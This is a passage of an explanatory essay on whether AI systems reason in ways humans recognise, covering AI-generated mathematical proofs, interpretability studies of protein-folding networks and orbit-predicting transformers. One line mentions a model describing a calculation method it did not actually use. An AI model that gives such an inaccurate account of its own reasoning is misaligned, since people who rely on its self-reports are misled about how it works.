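The proofs announced since then have been checked to very different degrees. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that certain algebraic expressions are easy to define but cannot be calculated efficiently. Both proofs came with Lean files, and Anthropic's passed three independently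 written checking programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

### Can mathematicians follow the arguments?

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

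The October manuscripts vary more, and so do opinions of them. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he read cited other people's work better.

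The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who had proved it would have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. People edited the paper on this result to make it more readable. They also helped prepare the manuscripts for an earlier release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, although the model generated the arguments. The clarity of a paper is therefore not good evidence of whether the model used a strategy people can understand, because people may have made the paper clearer and a familiar argument can be badly written.

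There is less evidence about whether the ideas themselves are familiar. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays an article in the Financial Times, quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London as calling the purported proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. It also mentions a report that researchers have verified the proof, but doesn't name them or explain how they did it. Even if the structures are familiar, a proof can combine them in a way that no mathematician would have tried.

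### Is a readable proof enough?

A readable proof may be all the interpretability that mathematics needs. Mathematicians rarely publish their false starts and hunches, and nobody rejects a theorem because its discoverer can't explain where the idea came from. If readers can follow each step of a proof and see why the steps fit together, they understand why the theorem is true, and knowing what happened inside the network would not add to that understanding.

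This seems right about a single theorem only if its proof is readable, and many recent proofs are not. A Lean file does not make up for this, because it can establish that a theorem is true while leaving mathematicians with no idea why. Caraiani says that mathematics has always been about understanding as well as proving. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University similarly describes solved problems as a proxy for what really matters, new understanding.

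Mathematicians can sometimes use a result before they understand it. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the proof had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Nobody had finished checking the proof, so for now his simplified work depends on an argument that might be wrong.

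Even a fully readable proof explains the theorem rather than the model. It does not help anyone predict which problems the model will fail to solve, or which of its unchecked proofs are most likely to contain a mistake. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model could not solve. That would help people predict where the model fails, even if they learned nothing about its internal computation. OpenAI has released some of the model's reasoning, but only as abridged summaries for ten of the 372 groups of results. A mathematician who reads one of these summaries cannot tell whether it describes how the model found the proof or, like Claude's account of carrying the one, describes a method the model did not use.

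## Do protein-structure models use rules a biologist would recognise?

Researchers have to infer the strategy of a network that predicts protein structures from its internal numbers, or from how its predictions change when they alter the protein, because the network does not write out its reasoning. In 2025 and 2026, these two approaches gave results that seem to conflict. Inside three of these networks, researchers found quantities that any biologist would recognise, such as electric charge and the distance between two parts of a chain. But others found that networks of this kind often keep predicting the same structure after changes to the protein that should have destroyed it.

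### From sequence to fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues, and its sequence is their order. The 20 common amino acids differ in size, charge and how well they mix with water. Short stretches of the chain tend to take one of a few local shapes. In an alpha helix, the chain coils like a spring. In a beta hairpin, two fairly straight strands lie side by side, joined by a sharp turn. The fold is the overall arrangement of these pieces.

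AlphaFold 2 and many of its successors start by searching databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lining up their sequences in a table called an alignment. The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If residue 10 is positive and residue 50 is negative in most species, but both charges are reversed in a few, the two residues probably touch, because a change in one seems to have required a matching change in the other. With enough pairs like this, a network can predict a fold without any information about physical forces.

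*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied three networks. OpenFold is a public reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and Boltz-1 follows the design of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. Both use alignments, while ESMFold takes a single sequence and passes it through ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden residues in natural proteins. Each network then processes the protein in a long stack of blocks called the trunk (48 blocks in ESMFold), and a final module turns the result into coordinates.

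The trunk maintains two representations and updates both as it goes. One has a vector $s_i$ for each residue, and the other has a vector $z_{ij}$ for each pair of residues. To pass information from residues to pairs, ESMFold calculates

$$\phi_{ij} = \left[\,u_i \odot v_j \;;\; u_i - v_j\,\right]$$

and adds the result to the pair representation. Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are simple transformations of the two residues' vectors. The first half multiplies them entry by entry, and the second half subtracts them. The multiplication would suit a rule about charge, because the product of two charges is positive if they are alike and negative if they are opposite.

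Information also passes from pairs to residues. The attention step, which decides how much residue $i$ takes from residue $j$, adds a number calculated from the pair's vector to its usual score:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d}} + \beta(z_{ij}).$$

If $z_{ij}$ indicates that two residues are close together, the network can use this to make them exchange more information.

### Turning helices into hairpins

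Lu and colleagues tested where in the trunk a network determines whether a region forms a helix or a hairpin. They used activation patching, which copies the network's internal values for one protein into its processing of another. For example, they ran the network on a donor protein with a hairpin and a target protein with two helices joined by a turn. They then replaced the target's values with the donor's in a region of 15 to 20 residues and checked whether the predicted structure now had a hairpin there. They also did the reverse, putting helices into hairpin proteins. With 200 target proteins and ten donors for each region, they ran about 10,000 such experiments.

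Replacing both representations in all 48 blocks of ESMFold transferred the donor's shape in about 40% of cases. The researchers then used these roughly 4,000 successful cases to test one block and one representation at a time. Replacing the residue vectors worked about 40% of the time in the first block, but hardly at all after the eighth. Replacing the pair vectors did little until about block 25 and worked best near block 35, where it succeeded about 22% of the time. These rates apply only to cases where the full replacement had worked. Across the original 10,000 cases, the best single-block replacements would have succeeded roughly 16% of the time for residue vectors and 9% for pair vectors.

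The early effect depends on information passing from residues to pairs. To measure this, the researchers calculated how far a patch had moved the pair representation from the target's values towards the donor's:

$$\alpha = \frac{(P - T)\cdot(D - T)}{\lVert D - T\rVert^2}.$$

Here $T$ and $D$ are the pair representations of the target and the donor, and $P$ is the target's after the patch. An $\alpha$ of 0 means that the target's pair representation has not moved towards the donor's, and 1 means that it matches the donor's. After a patch to the residue vectors in the first block, $\alpha$ rose quickly over about ten blocks and then changed little. When the researchers blocked the route from residues to pairs during those ten blocks, $\alpha$ did not rise. Removing the same route early also reduced hairpin formation almost to zero, while removing it after block 12 had no effect.

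OpenFold behaved much like ESMFold. In Boltz-1, residues can pass information to pairs only in the first four blocks, and pair patches worked across almost the whole trunk. Lu and colleagues explain that nothing later in Boltz-1 overwrites a patched pair vector, whereas in the other two networks the residue vectors soon overwrite an early patch. The timing of the two stages therefore depends partly on the network's design. An early transfer from residues to pairs was likely anyway, because the pair representation starts with little more than the residues' positions in the chain. But the design of ESMFold and OpenFold allowed the transfer to continue throughout the trunk, and training concentrated it at the start.

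A real protein might not form the patched structures. The networks gave them low confidence, and the researchers searched for sequences that would fold into them but found none. Pasting the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence produced hairpins less often than patching the trunk did. Patching can therefore put the network into states that no natural input would produce, which is a general weakness of the method. The experiments also covered only short, local shapes, so contacts between distant parts of a large protein may depend on another mechanism.

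### Charge early, distance late

The researchers looked for what the network transfers in the early blocks. Facing strands of a hairpin often carry opposite charges, which attract each other and help to hold the hairpin together. The researchers found a direction for charge by taking the difference between the mean representations of positively and negatively charged residues. This direction separated the two kinds of residue almost perfectly in all three networks. In proteins with two neighbouring helices, they then steered one helix towards positive charge and the other towards negative. Steering in the early blocks made all three networks predict hairpins.

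As a control, the researchers gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge. The strands moved about 10 ångströms apart whether both were positive or both negative. Opposite charges drew pairs of helices closer together. If the direction had mainly encoded something else, such as residue length, making both strands more positive and making both more negative should have had opposite effects. So the results fit the rule that like charges repel and opposite charges attract.

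But the control is incomplete, because the same-charge tests used hairpins while the opposite-charge tests used helices. The strands of a hairpin start close together, so almost any damage will move them apart. Putting opposite charges on hairpins with the same force, and like charges on helices, would have helped to rule out damage as the cause.

Attraction also does not explain why a helix should turn into a strand, since two helices with opposite charges could move closer and remain helices. Charge is also a secondary influence on hairpins, which hold together mainly through hydrogen bonds along the backbone. The network may have learned a statistical fact about proteins, that facing strands often have opposite charges, rather than a law of electrostatics. A biologist would recognise either, but only the law would apply reliably to unfamiliar molecules.

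In the later blocks, the pair representation becomes roughly a map of the distances between residues. Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe in each block to predict the distance between two residues from their pair vector. Accuracy was low in the first block and rose until the probes explained about 90% of the variation in distance ($R^2 \approx 0.9$). They then steered the vectors for pairs that would face each other in a hairpin towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms. This also induced hairpins, most often in the middle and late blocks. However, they steered by 20 standard deviations, compared with 3 for charge, which probably took the network well outside its normal range.

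In a gentler test, the researchers multiplied the entire pair representation by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the final module. Larger factors expanded the predicted protein and smaller ones shrank it, while scaling the residue vectors in the same way had no detectable effect. The final module therefore takes distances from the pair representation. The designers had made it likely that distance would be easy to read at the end, because they trained the trunk partly on how well its representations predicted structural quantities, but they did not specify how the network should calculate distance.

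The networks' pair representations are also partly interchangeable. The researchers found a linear transformation, essentially a rotation with some rescaling, that converts one network's pair vectors into another's. When they patched converted vectors into ESMFold, those from OpenFold transferred the donor's shape in about 15% of cases and those from Boltz-1 in about 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own vectors. As before, this worked only in the late blocks. The three networks seem to organise geometry in similar ways, but converting vectors between them loses many details.

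### What sparse autoencoders add

Lu and colleagues tested only charge and distance, which they had chosen in advance. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, searched more broadly by training sparse autoencoders at five depths of ESMFold's trunk. A language model labelled each of the 8,567 working features they obtained. In the pair representation, 91% of features had labels about geometry, such as contacts between distant residues or the pairing of strands, compared with 57% in the residue representation.

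Liu and colleagues trained probes on ESM-2's final layer, with and without the trunk's features, to find out what the trunk contributes. The table gives each probe's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With the trunk's features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether a pairing of strands continues | 0.644 | 0.853 |
| Whether two paired strands run the same way | 0.873 | 0.959 |
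| Whether a residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether a residue is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk adds a lot of information about relations between residues but almost none about individual residues, because the language model already supplies most of that. This agrees with the division of labour Lu and colleagues found. Information also flowed mainly from residues to pairs. About a third of what drove the pair features came from the residue representation, compared with only about 6% in the other direction.

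The third row shows that the pair representation contains more than distances. Parallel and antiparallel strands lie almost equally far apart, so distance alone predicts their direction barely better than chance, at 0.511. The pair features alone reached 0.965. Distance was also harder to recover from the pair representation than in the earlier study. In the last block, the features explained 69% of the variation in distance, and the raw pair vectors explained 67%. The two studies used different proteins and pairs, so each study's figure may be right for its own sample.

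The researchers then traced which features influence which. When they removed a feature, the features it supposedly drove changed more than in a matched control, by a factor of 1.42 for residues and 1.64 for pairs. These effects are real but modest. The researchers judged that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the connections. One supported connection runs from a feature for leucine, an amino acid that avoids water, to a feature for distant residues coming close together. This fits because leucine tends to end up inside the protein, where distant parts of the chain meet. One connection they rejected runs from glycine and histidine to a bond that only cysteine can form.

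The 73% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often random pairs of features would also seem reasonable. One of the supported connections is between exposed acidic residues and pairs of residues that are far apart in the sequence but close together in the folded protein. It was counted as supported on the grounds that exposed residues tend to pair. A generous judge could justify many connections this way. Removing any single feature left the predicted fold largely unchanged, so no short list of features describes how the network works.

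Migliorini and colleagues found similar biological features in Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 that also estimates how tightly a drug binds. Using 291 of 16,384 features, they predicted about half the variation in those estimates. Many of the most useful features responded to the drug rather than the protein, and nobody has yet worked out which chemical properties they represent. The researchers did not alter the features to test whether Boltz-2 relies on them.

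### Destroying a binding site

If a network has learned the physics of proteins, its predictions should change when the forces change. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, four networks that predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule that binds to it (a ligand).

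The researchers began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Positively charged residues in the enzyme hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers altered the 11 residues closest to the ATP in three ways. They replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water. Finally, they replaced each residue with one very different from the original in size and polarity. In another test, they left the protein unchanged and gave the ATP a positively charged tail.

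The researchers ran physics simulations, which calculate the forces between atoms, to estimate how often the ligand should stay in its pocket.

| Change | Bound in simulation | What the networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four placed the ATP correctly or nearly so |
| 11 residues to glycine | 42% | All four kept nearly the same position |
| 11 residues to phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept the ATP fully in the pocket; the others moved it only partly |
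| 11 residues to dissimilar ones | 0% | The ATP stayed in the pocket |
| ATP's tail given a charge of +3 | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly; the others barely moved it |

The glycine test is weak evidence that the models haven't learned physics, because ATP still bound 42% of the time in the simulation. It could still touch the backbone, and nothing blocked its way into the pocket. The phenylalanine test is much stronger evidence, because several predictions had overlapping atoms, which no plausible theory of proteins allows.

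The researchers then made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes and predicted the results with AlphaFold 3. Before any changes, 78% of predictions with a confidence score above 80 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position. Afterwards, the figure fell to between 42% and 52%, depending on the change. If the groups before and after are comparable, the changes dislodged the ligand in a third to almost half of the cases that AlphaFold had got right. This suggests that AlphaFold responds to the binding site, but much less than it should.

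These networks also have to place the ligand somewhere because it is part of their input, whereas the simulations tested whether it would bind at all. A chemist told that a ligand must bind somewhere might also choose the old pocket, for lack of a better place. This could justify some of the predictions, but not the overlapping atoms.

The networks did better when the researchers added methyl groups to the sugar glucose, which block its hydrogen bonds. In the simulation, unmodified glucose bound 91% of the time, compared with 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and 0% with three. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket as the number of methyl groups increased, while Boltz-1 responded more slowly. Chai-1 removed the sugar at the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but it seems too early, because glucose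 with one methyl group still usually bound in their simulation.

### Changing 40% of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered the whole protein instead of one pocket. They took 200 proteins that were not in AlphaFold 3's training data and replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of their residues. They chose the most disruptive replacements possible, such as swapping a small residue that avoids water for a large polar one. They concentrated on the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to be inside the protein, and got almost the same results when they targeted buried residues directly.

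They then compared AlphaFold's prediction for each altered protein with its prediction for the original, using the TM-score. For a protein of $L$ residues, this is

$$\mathrm{TM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{1 + (d_i/d_0)^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the two positions of residue $i$ when the structures are superimposed as closely as possible, and $d_0$ depends on the protein's length. Identical structures score 1, and biologists usually treat 0.5 or more as the same fold. Single-chain proteins stayed above 0.5 on average even with 40% of their residues changed. More than 40% of multi-chain proteins also stayed above 0.5 at that level, although the places where their chains meet changed after far fewer substitutions. Deleting up to 10% of the residues also left most single-chain predictions with the same fold.

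A score of 0.5 is a lenient standard. In a protein of 150 residues, $d_0$ is about 4.6 ångströms, so the score would still be 0.5 if every residue moved that far. AlphaFold's predictions therefore changed but kept the same general shape. Its confidence score fell from 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced to 0.62 with 20% replaced, just above the usual threshold of 0.6, and dropped into the low range at 40%. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, but it is hard to believe that many would still fold with 40% of their residues replaced by the worst available choices.

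ESMFold was much more sensitive to these changes than AlphaFold. As the share of changed residues rose from 20% to 40%, ESMFold's predictions changed abruptly, while AlphaFold's changed gradually. For one protein with 40% of its residues changed, AlphaFold's new prediction scored 0.753 against its original and ESMFold's scored 0.293. Feldman and colleagues do not claim that ESMFold's new structures were right. A network can also change its prediction because an input is unlike its training data, so sensitivity alone doesn't show that it has learned physics.

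Fold-switching proteins, which can take two different folds depending on conditions such as what they are bound to, provide a more specific test. In 15 of these natural proteins, the researchers targeted the changes at regions that earlier work had linked to switching. AlphaFold's predictions again stayed close to its original ones, with an average TM-score of 0.63 before the 40% level. ESMFold's predictions diverged substantially beyond 10%, though less than they had for the other proteins.

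These proteins can fold into another shape, so the possibility that an altered protein might not fold at all does not justify AlphaFold's predictions. But the researchers used disruptive replacements in the relevant regions, not necessarily the mutations known to cause a switch, so nobody knows which of the 15 proteins should have switched, unfolded or stayed as they were. The test shows that AlphaFold is not very sensitive to changes in these regions, but not how often it predicted the wrong fold. Masters and colleagues cite related research which found that when AlphaFold does predict a protein's second fold, it relies on having memorised the structure.

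### The alignment may hide the changes

AlphaFold uses the sequences of a protein's relatives as well as the protein's own sequence. Replacing 11 residues in CDK2 changes less than 4% of its chain, so a database search will probably return the same relatives as before. Masters and colleagues acknowledge this. Only one row of the alignment has changed, and many of the other rows are still sequences of enzymes that bind ATP.

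Much the same may be true when 40% of a protein has changed. The other 60% still matches its relatives, and two natural proteins that share 60% of their residues almost always have the same fold. AlphaFold could have learned this rule from evolved proteins, where it works because natural selection usually removes proteins that fail to fold. The rule gives the wrong answer when researchers make changes that selection would have removed.

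ESMFold uses no alignment, so this would help explain why it responds sooner. But the two networks differ in their training and design, and Feldman and colleagues list the alignment as only one of four possible explanations. Another is that AlphaFold learned almost entirely from stable proteins, with few examples of mutations that destroy one. A clearer test would be to make the same replacements in every row of the alignment. If AlphaFold's prediction then changed, the unchanged sequences of related proteins had probably been what kept it the same.

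Feldman and colleagues also found that the predicted folds of unfamiliar proteins were as resistant to change as those of familiar ones. Half of the 200 proteins counted as unfamiliar because they had no relative in the training data that shared 30% or more of their sequence. If AlphaFold were simply matching sequences to memorised structures, the predicted folds of the familiar proteins should have been more resistant.

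This counts against AlphaFold having memorised particular sequences, but it may still have memorised folds, since proteins with very different sequences can have the same fold. When the researchers searched the older structures for the closest match in shape to each protein, AlphaFold's confidence was higher where the match was better. The correlation for single-chain proteins was 0.39, compared with 0.03 for similarity in sequence. This correlation could partly arise because common folds are also easier to predict. A protein can be absent from AlphaFold's structural data but have many relatives in the sequence databases, so its sequence alignment could still constrain the predicted fold.

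### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned some physics. A protein normally settles into a shape with low energy, and finding that shape requires judging how good any given shape is and searching through an enormous number of them. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, which it uses to judge shapes, and that it uses the alignment to find roughly the right region to search.

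Researchers tested AlphaFold by giving it a protein's sequence and a candidate structure to start from, but no alignment. They scored each candidate by AlphaFold's confidence and by how closely AlphaFold's output matched the candidate. These scores ranked good and bad structures as accurately as the best methods available. AlphaFold must therefore have learned something about which shapes suit which sequences, beyond the information in an alignment.

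Their results can be compatible with the mutation tests. Roney and Ovchinnikov kept the sequence the same and compared different shapes, whereas Feldman and colleagues changed the sequence. Whether a protein with sequence $q$ folds at all depends on the difference

$$\Delta G(q) = G_{\text{folded}}(q) - G_{\text{unfolded}}(q).$$

A network could learn to choose the best folded shape but learn little about the unfolded state, which is largely missing from its training data. Given a sequence too damaged to fold, it might then predict the usual fold for its protein family, as the best of the folded options. Its confidence score could still fall, as AlphaFold 3's eventually did.

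However, a useful energy function should help to predict how much a mutation weakens a protein. Liu and colleagues at first seemed to find single features in ESMFold that could predict this. But when they tested the features on proteins they had not used to choose them, the AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing. This result concerns single features in a different network, so it does not refute the claim that AlphaFold 2 learned an energy function. Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking test also can't distinguish an energy function from a detailed representation of what natural proteins look like, because natural proteins are the low-energy shapes that researchers have observed.

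### New ligands in a familiar pocket

Accurate predictions for new molecules would suggest that the networks learned something general, whether or not it is physics. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested this on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had determined but not yet published the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, of which 489 were clear enough to use.

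AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their true positions. Boltz-2 placed 53% that accurately, and DOCK3.7, a conventional program that scores positions with physics-inspired formulas, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data. It placed some ligands very different from those in its training data to within 1 ångström, so it cannot have relied only on recalling similar ligands.

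The ligands were new, but as many as 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures, which contain the same pocket, were public before the networks' training data ended. A network could have learned from them that a flat ring usually sits against one residue of the pocket and that certain groups form hydrogen bonds with another. These patterns would also help with new ligands, and a medicinal chemist who had worked on Mac1 would use them too.

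The networks did badly when a ligand changed the shape of the protein. In 20 of the structures, a loop swings open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold predicted none of these changes. In 19 others, the backbone twists, and AlphaFold predicted four of these twists correctly, along with eight that did not occur. The crystals may have caused some of the changes, which would make them harder to predict from the protein and ligand alone. AlphaFold often put the ligand in the right place even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learn patterns of interaction rather than a deeper representation of physics.

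In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested an updated version of Boltz-1 on GPCRs, which are receptors in the cell membrane and the targets of many drugs. They chose 253 complexes from receptor families missing from Boltz-1's training data. The model predicted the receptors' main structure well, with an average error of 1.44 ångströms. But its top-ranked prediction for the ligand was within 2.5 ångströms of the true position only 37% of the time, or 45% when any of its top five predictions counted.

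Some ligands bind away from a receptor's main pocket, but the network often placed these in the main pocket anyway. It likewise left ATP in the old site after the site had changed. As with Mac1, similarity to the training data was a poor predictor of which complexes it got right. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Boltz-2, nearly all the improvement came from the 73 complexes that were in its training data. On the other 180, it did not beat the older version by more than chance could explain. Most of the team work at Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend for correcting such predictions, though this comparison involved only the two versions of Boltz.

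### Can a network use charge and still ignore it?

The evidence on Boltz-1 is mixed. Lu and colleagues could make it predict hairpins by steering its representation of charge. But it still placed ATP, which is negatively charged, in a pocket that had lost the positively charged residues that hold it there. These findings are compatible because a network can calculate a familiar quantity, such as charge, but give it too little weight.

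Suppose a simplified network predicts whether two residues touch by adding up evidence. Related proteins contribute 6 points, and a pair of opposite charges contributes 1. The network turns the total $t$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-t})$, so a total of 7 gives 99.9%. If one residue is replaced so that the charges are alike, their contribution becomes −1 and the total falls to 5, but the probability is still 99.3%. Without the related proteins, the same replacement would reduce the probability from 73% to 27%. The network has a correct rule about charge, but the rule almost never changes the answer in ordinary use.

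If something like this happens in Boltz-1, researchers could check it by altering the pocket and measuring how the network internally represents the charge of the altered residues. If that represented charge stays the same, the alignment may be masking the mutation. If it changes but the distances do not, the network represents the mutation but gives it too little weight. The test would also need to include the ligand, because Lu and colleagues studied charge only within protein chains.

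Biologists also relied on related proteins long before AlphaFold. In homology modelling, they predicted a new protein's structure by finding a relative with a known structure and copying its fold. Feldman and colleagues compare AlphaFold to a similar method, threading, which tries a sequence against a library of known folds. A biologist would therefore recognise much of what these networks seem to do. But a biologist who saw 11 bulky residues filling the pocket would also know not to copy the relative's structure there.

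## Do models that predict physical systems find the physicists' laws?

Nobody has a complete theory of protein folding to compare a network with. Planetary orbits are easier to study, because physicists know the law that governs them and can simulate as many as they like. There are also two well-known human accounts of them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that attracts any two bodies to each other,

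$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the bodies' masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also applies where the ellipses fail, such as when a second planet disturbs the orbit.

A network that predicts orbits well might have learned Newton's laws, Kepler's laws or neither. Researchers often ask whether such a network has a world model, meaning an internal representation of a system's states and rules, or only regularities that are good enough for prediction.

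### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

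The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position. They gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, which should have been plenty for a model that already calculated forces internally. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on forces from about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three did not include the distance.

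Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look. The samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the model was the same each time. If its predictions followed no simple function of the masses and the distance, the search would fit accidental patterns in each sample and return a different formula every time. So the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but the model may not be switching between laws.

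To check the search, the researchers ran it on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar examples. The search found Newton's law in all five samples. But this method had an advantage over the transformer because it was given the masses. The transformer received only the planet's path, which hardly depends on the planet's own mass when the star is much heavier, so it could not work out the mass it needed to predict the force.

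Missing information does not fully explain the failure. The researchers included two force values from each test system in the training data, so the model could have learned the effect of the masses. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the search returned $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$. In the test on our solar system, the planets' masses made no difference because the researchers had scaled each orbit's forces to a maximum of 1.

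### The inductive bias probe

The force test is one case of a more general method, the inductive bias probe. It assumes that a world model assigns every input to a state. In a board game, the state is the arrangement of the pieces. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a player who thinks in terms of the board will give the same answer to any question about it, whichever sequence led to it. The probe fine-tunes a model on many small datasets with made-up answers that depend only on the state, and checks whether the model's predictions for other inputs also depend only on the state.

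If the number of states is finite and every answer is 0 or 1, the probe produces two scores. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state of input $x$, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. Then

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) \neq \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions. For example, suppose that inputs 1 and 2 share a state, as do inputs 3 and 4, and that a model makes these predictions after fine-tuning on three datasets:

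| Dataset | Predictions for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Third | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

The model's R-IB is 4/6 and its D-IB is 8/12.

An ideal model would have an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB would be about 1/2, because Vafa and colleagues choose each state's answer by the equivalent of a coin toss, so two different states have the same answer in about half of the datasets. A model that guessed at random would score about 1/2 on both measures. A model that always answered 0 would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect on both.

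An orbit's state varies continuously, so the researchers compared the transformer with an ideal predictor that knew the state. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also tested models trained on the board game Othello. Nearly all the transformer's top choices were legal moves, but it scored only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. This seems to be partly because it treats boards with the same legal next moves as alike. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. It was trained to predict the next move, which doesn't always require knowing the whole board.

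These scores can be misleading, though. A transformer that had never seen an Othello game, and learned each small dataset from scratch, scored 0.71 and 0.84, matching the Othello-trained model on one measure and beating it on the other. Yet the Othello-trained model learned to tell which colour had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, against 75% for the other transformer. It must have learned something useful about boards that the scores didn't measure.

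Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores also learn new tasks of this kind better, but they give the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy on the three tasks are the same size as the published figures but negative (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), meaning that models with better scores did worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from a single untrained network with a nearly perfect D-IB and low accuracy. There is therefore poor evidence that the probe predicts how well a model will learn new tasks. The force test, which uses a quantity that physicists care about, is more convincing than the scores.

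### A distorted map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer failed partly because of the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random vector, so the network has to learn the layout of space from the orbits, including that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10.

Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its vector in the original model. The probe reached an R² of about 0.86, which leaves 14% of the variation unexplained. Because the bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), that means a typical error of about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When the researchers used the probe to draw a circular orbit, it came out as four fuzzy clouds.

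A network needs accurate positions to calculate the distance in Newton's law. The model may have had them even though the linear map was poor, because every bin had its own vector and later layers could have recovered the position in a more complicated way. The accuracy of the predictions suggests that they did.

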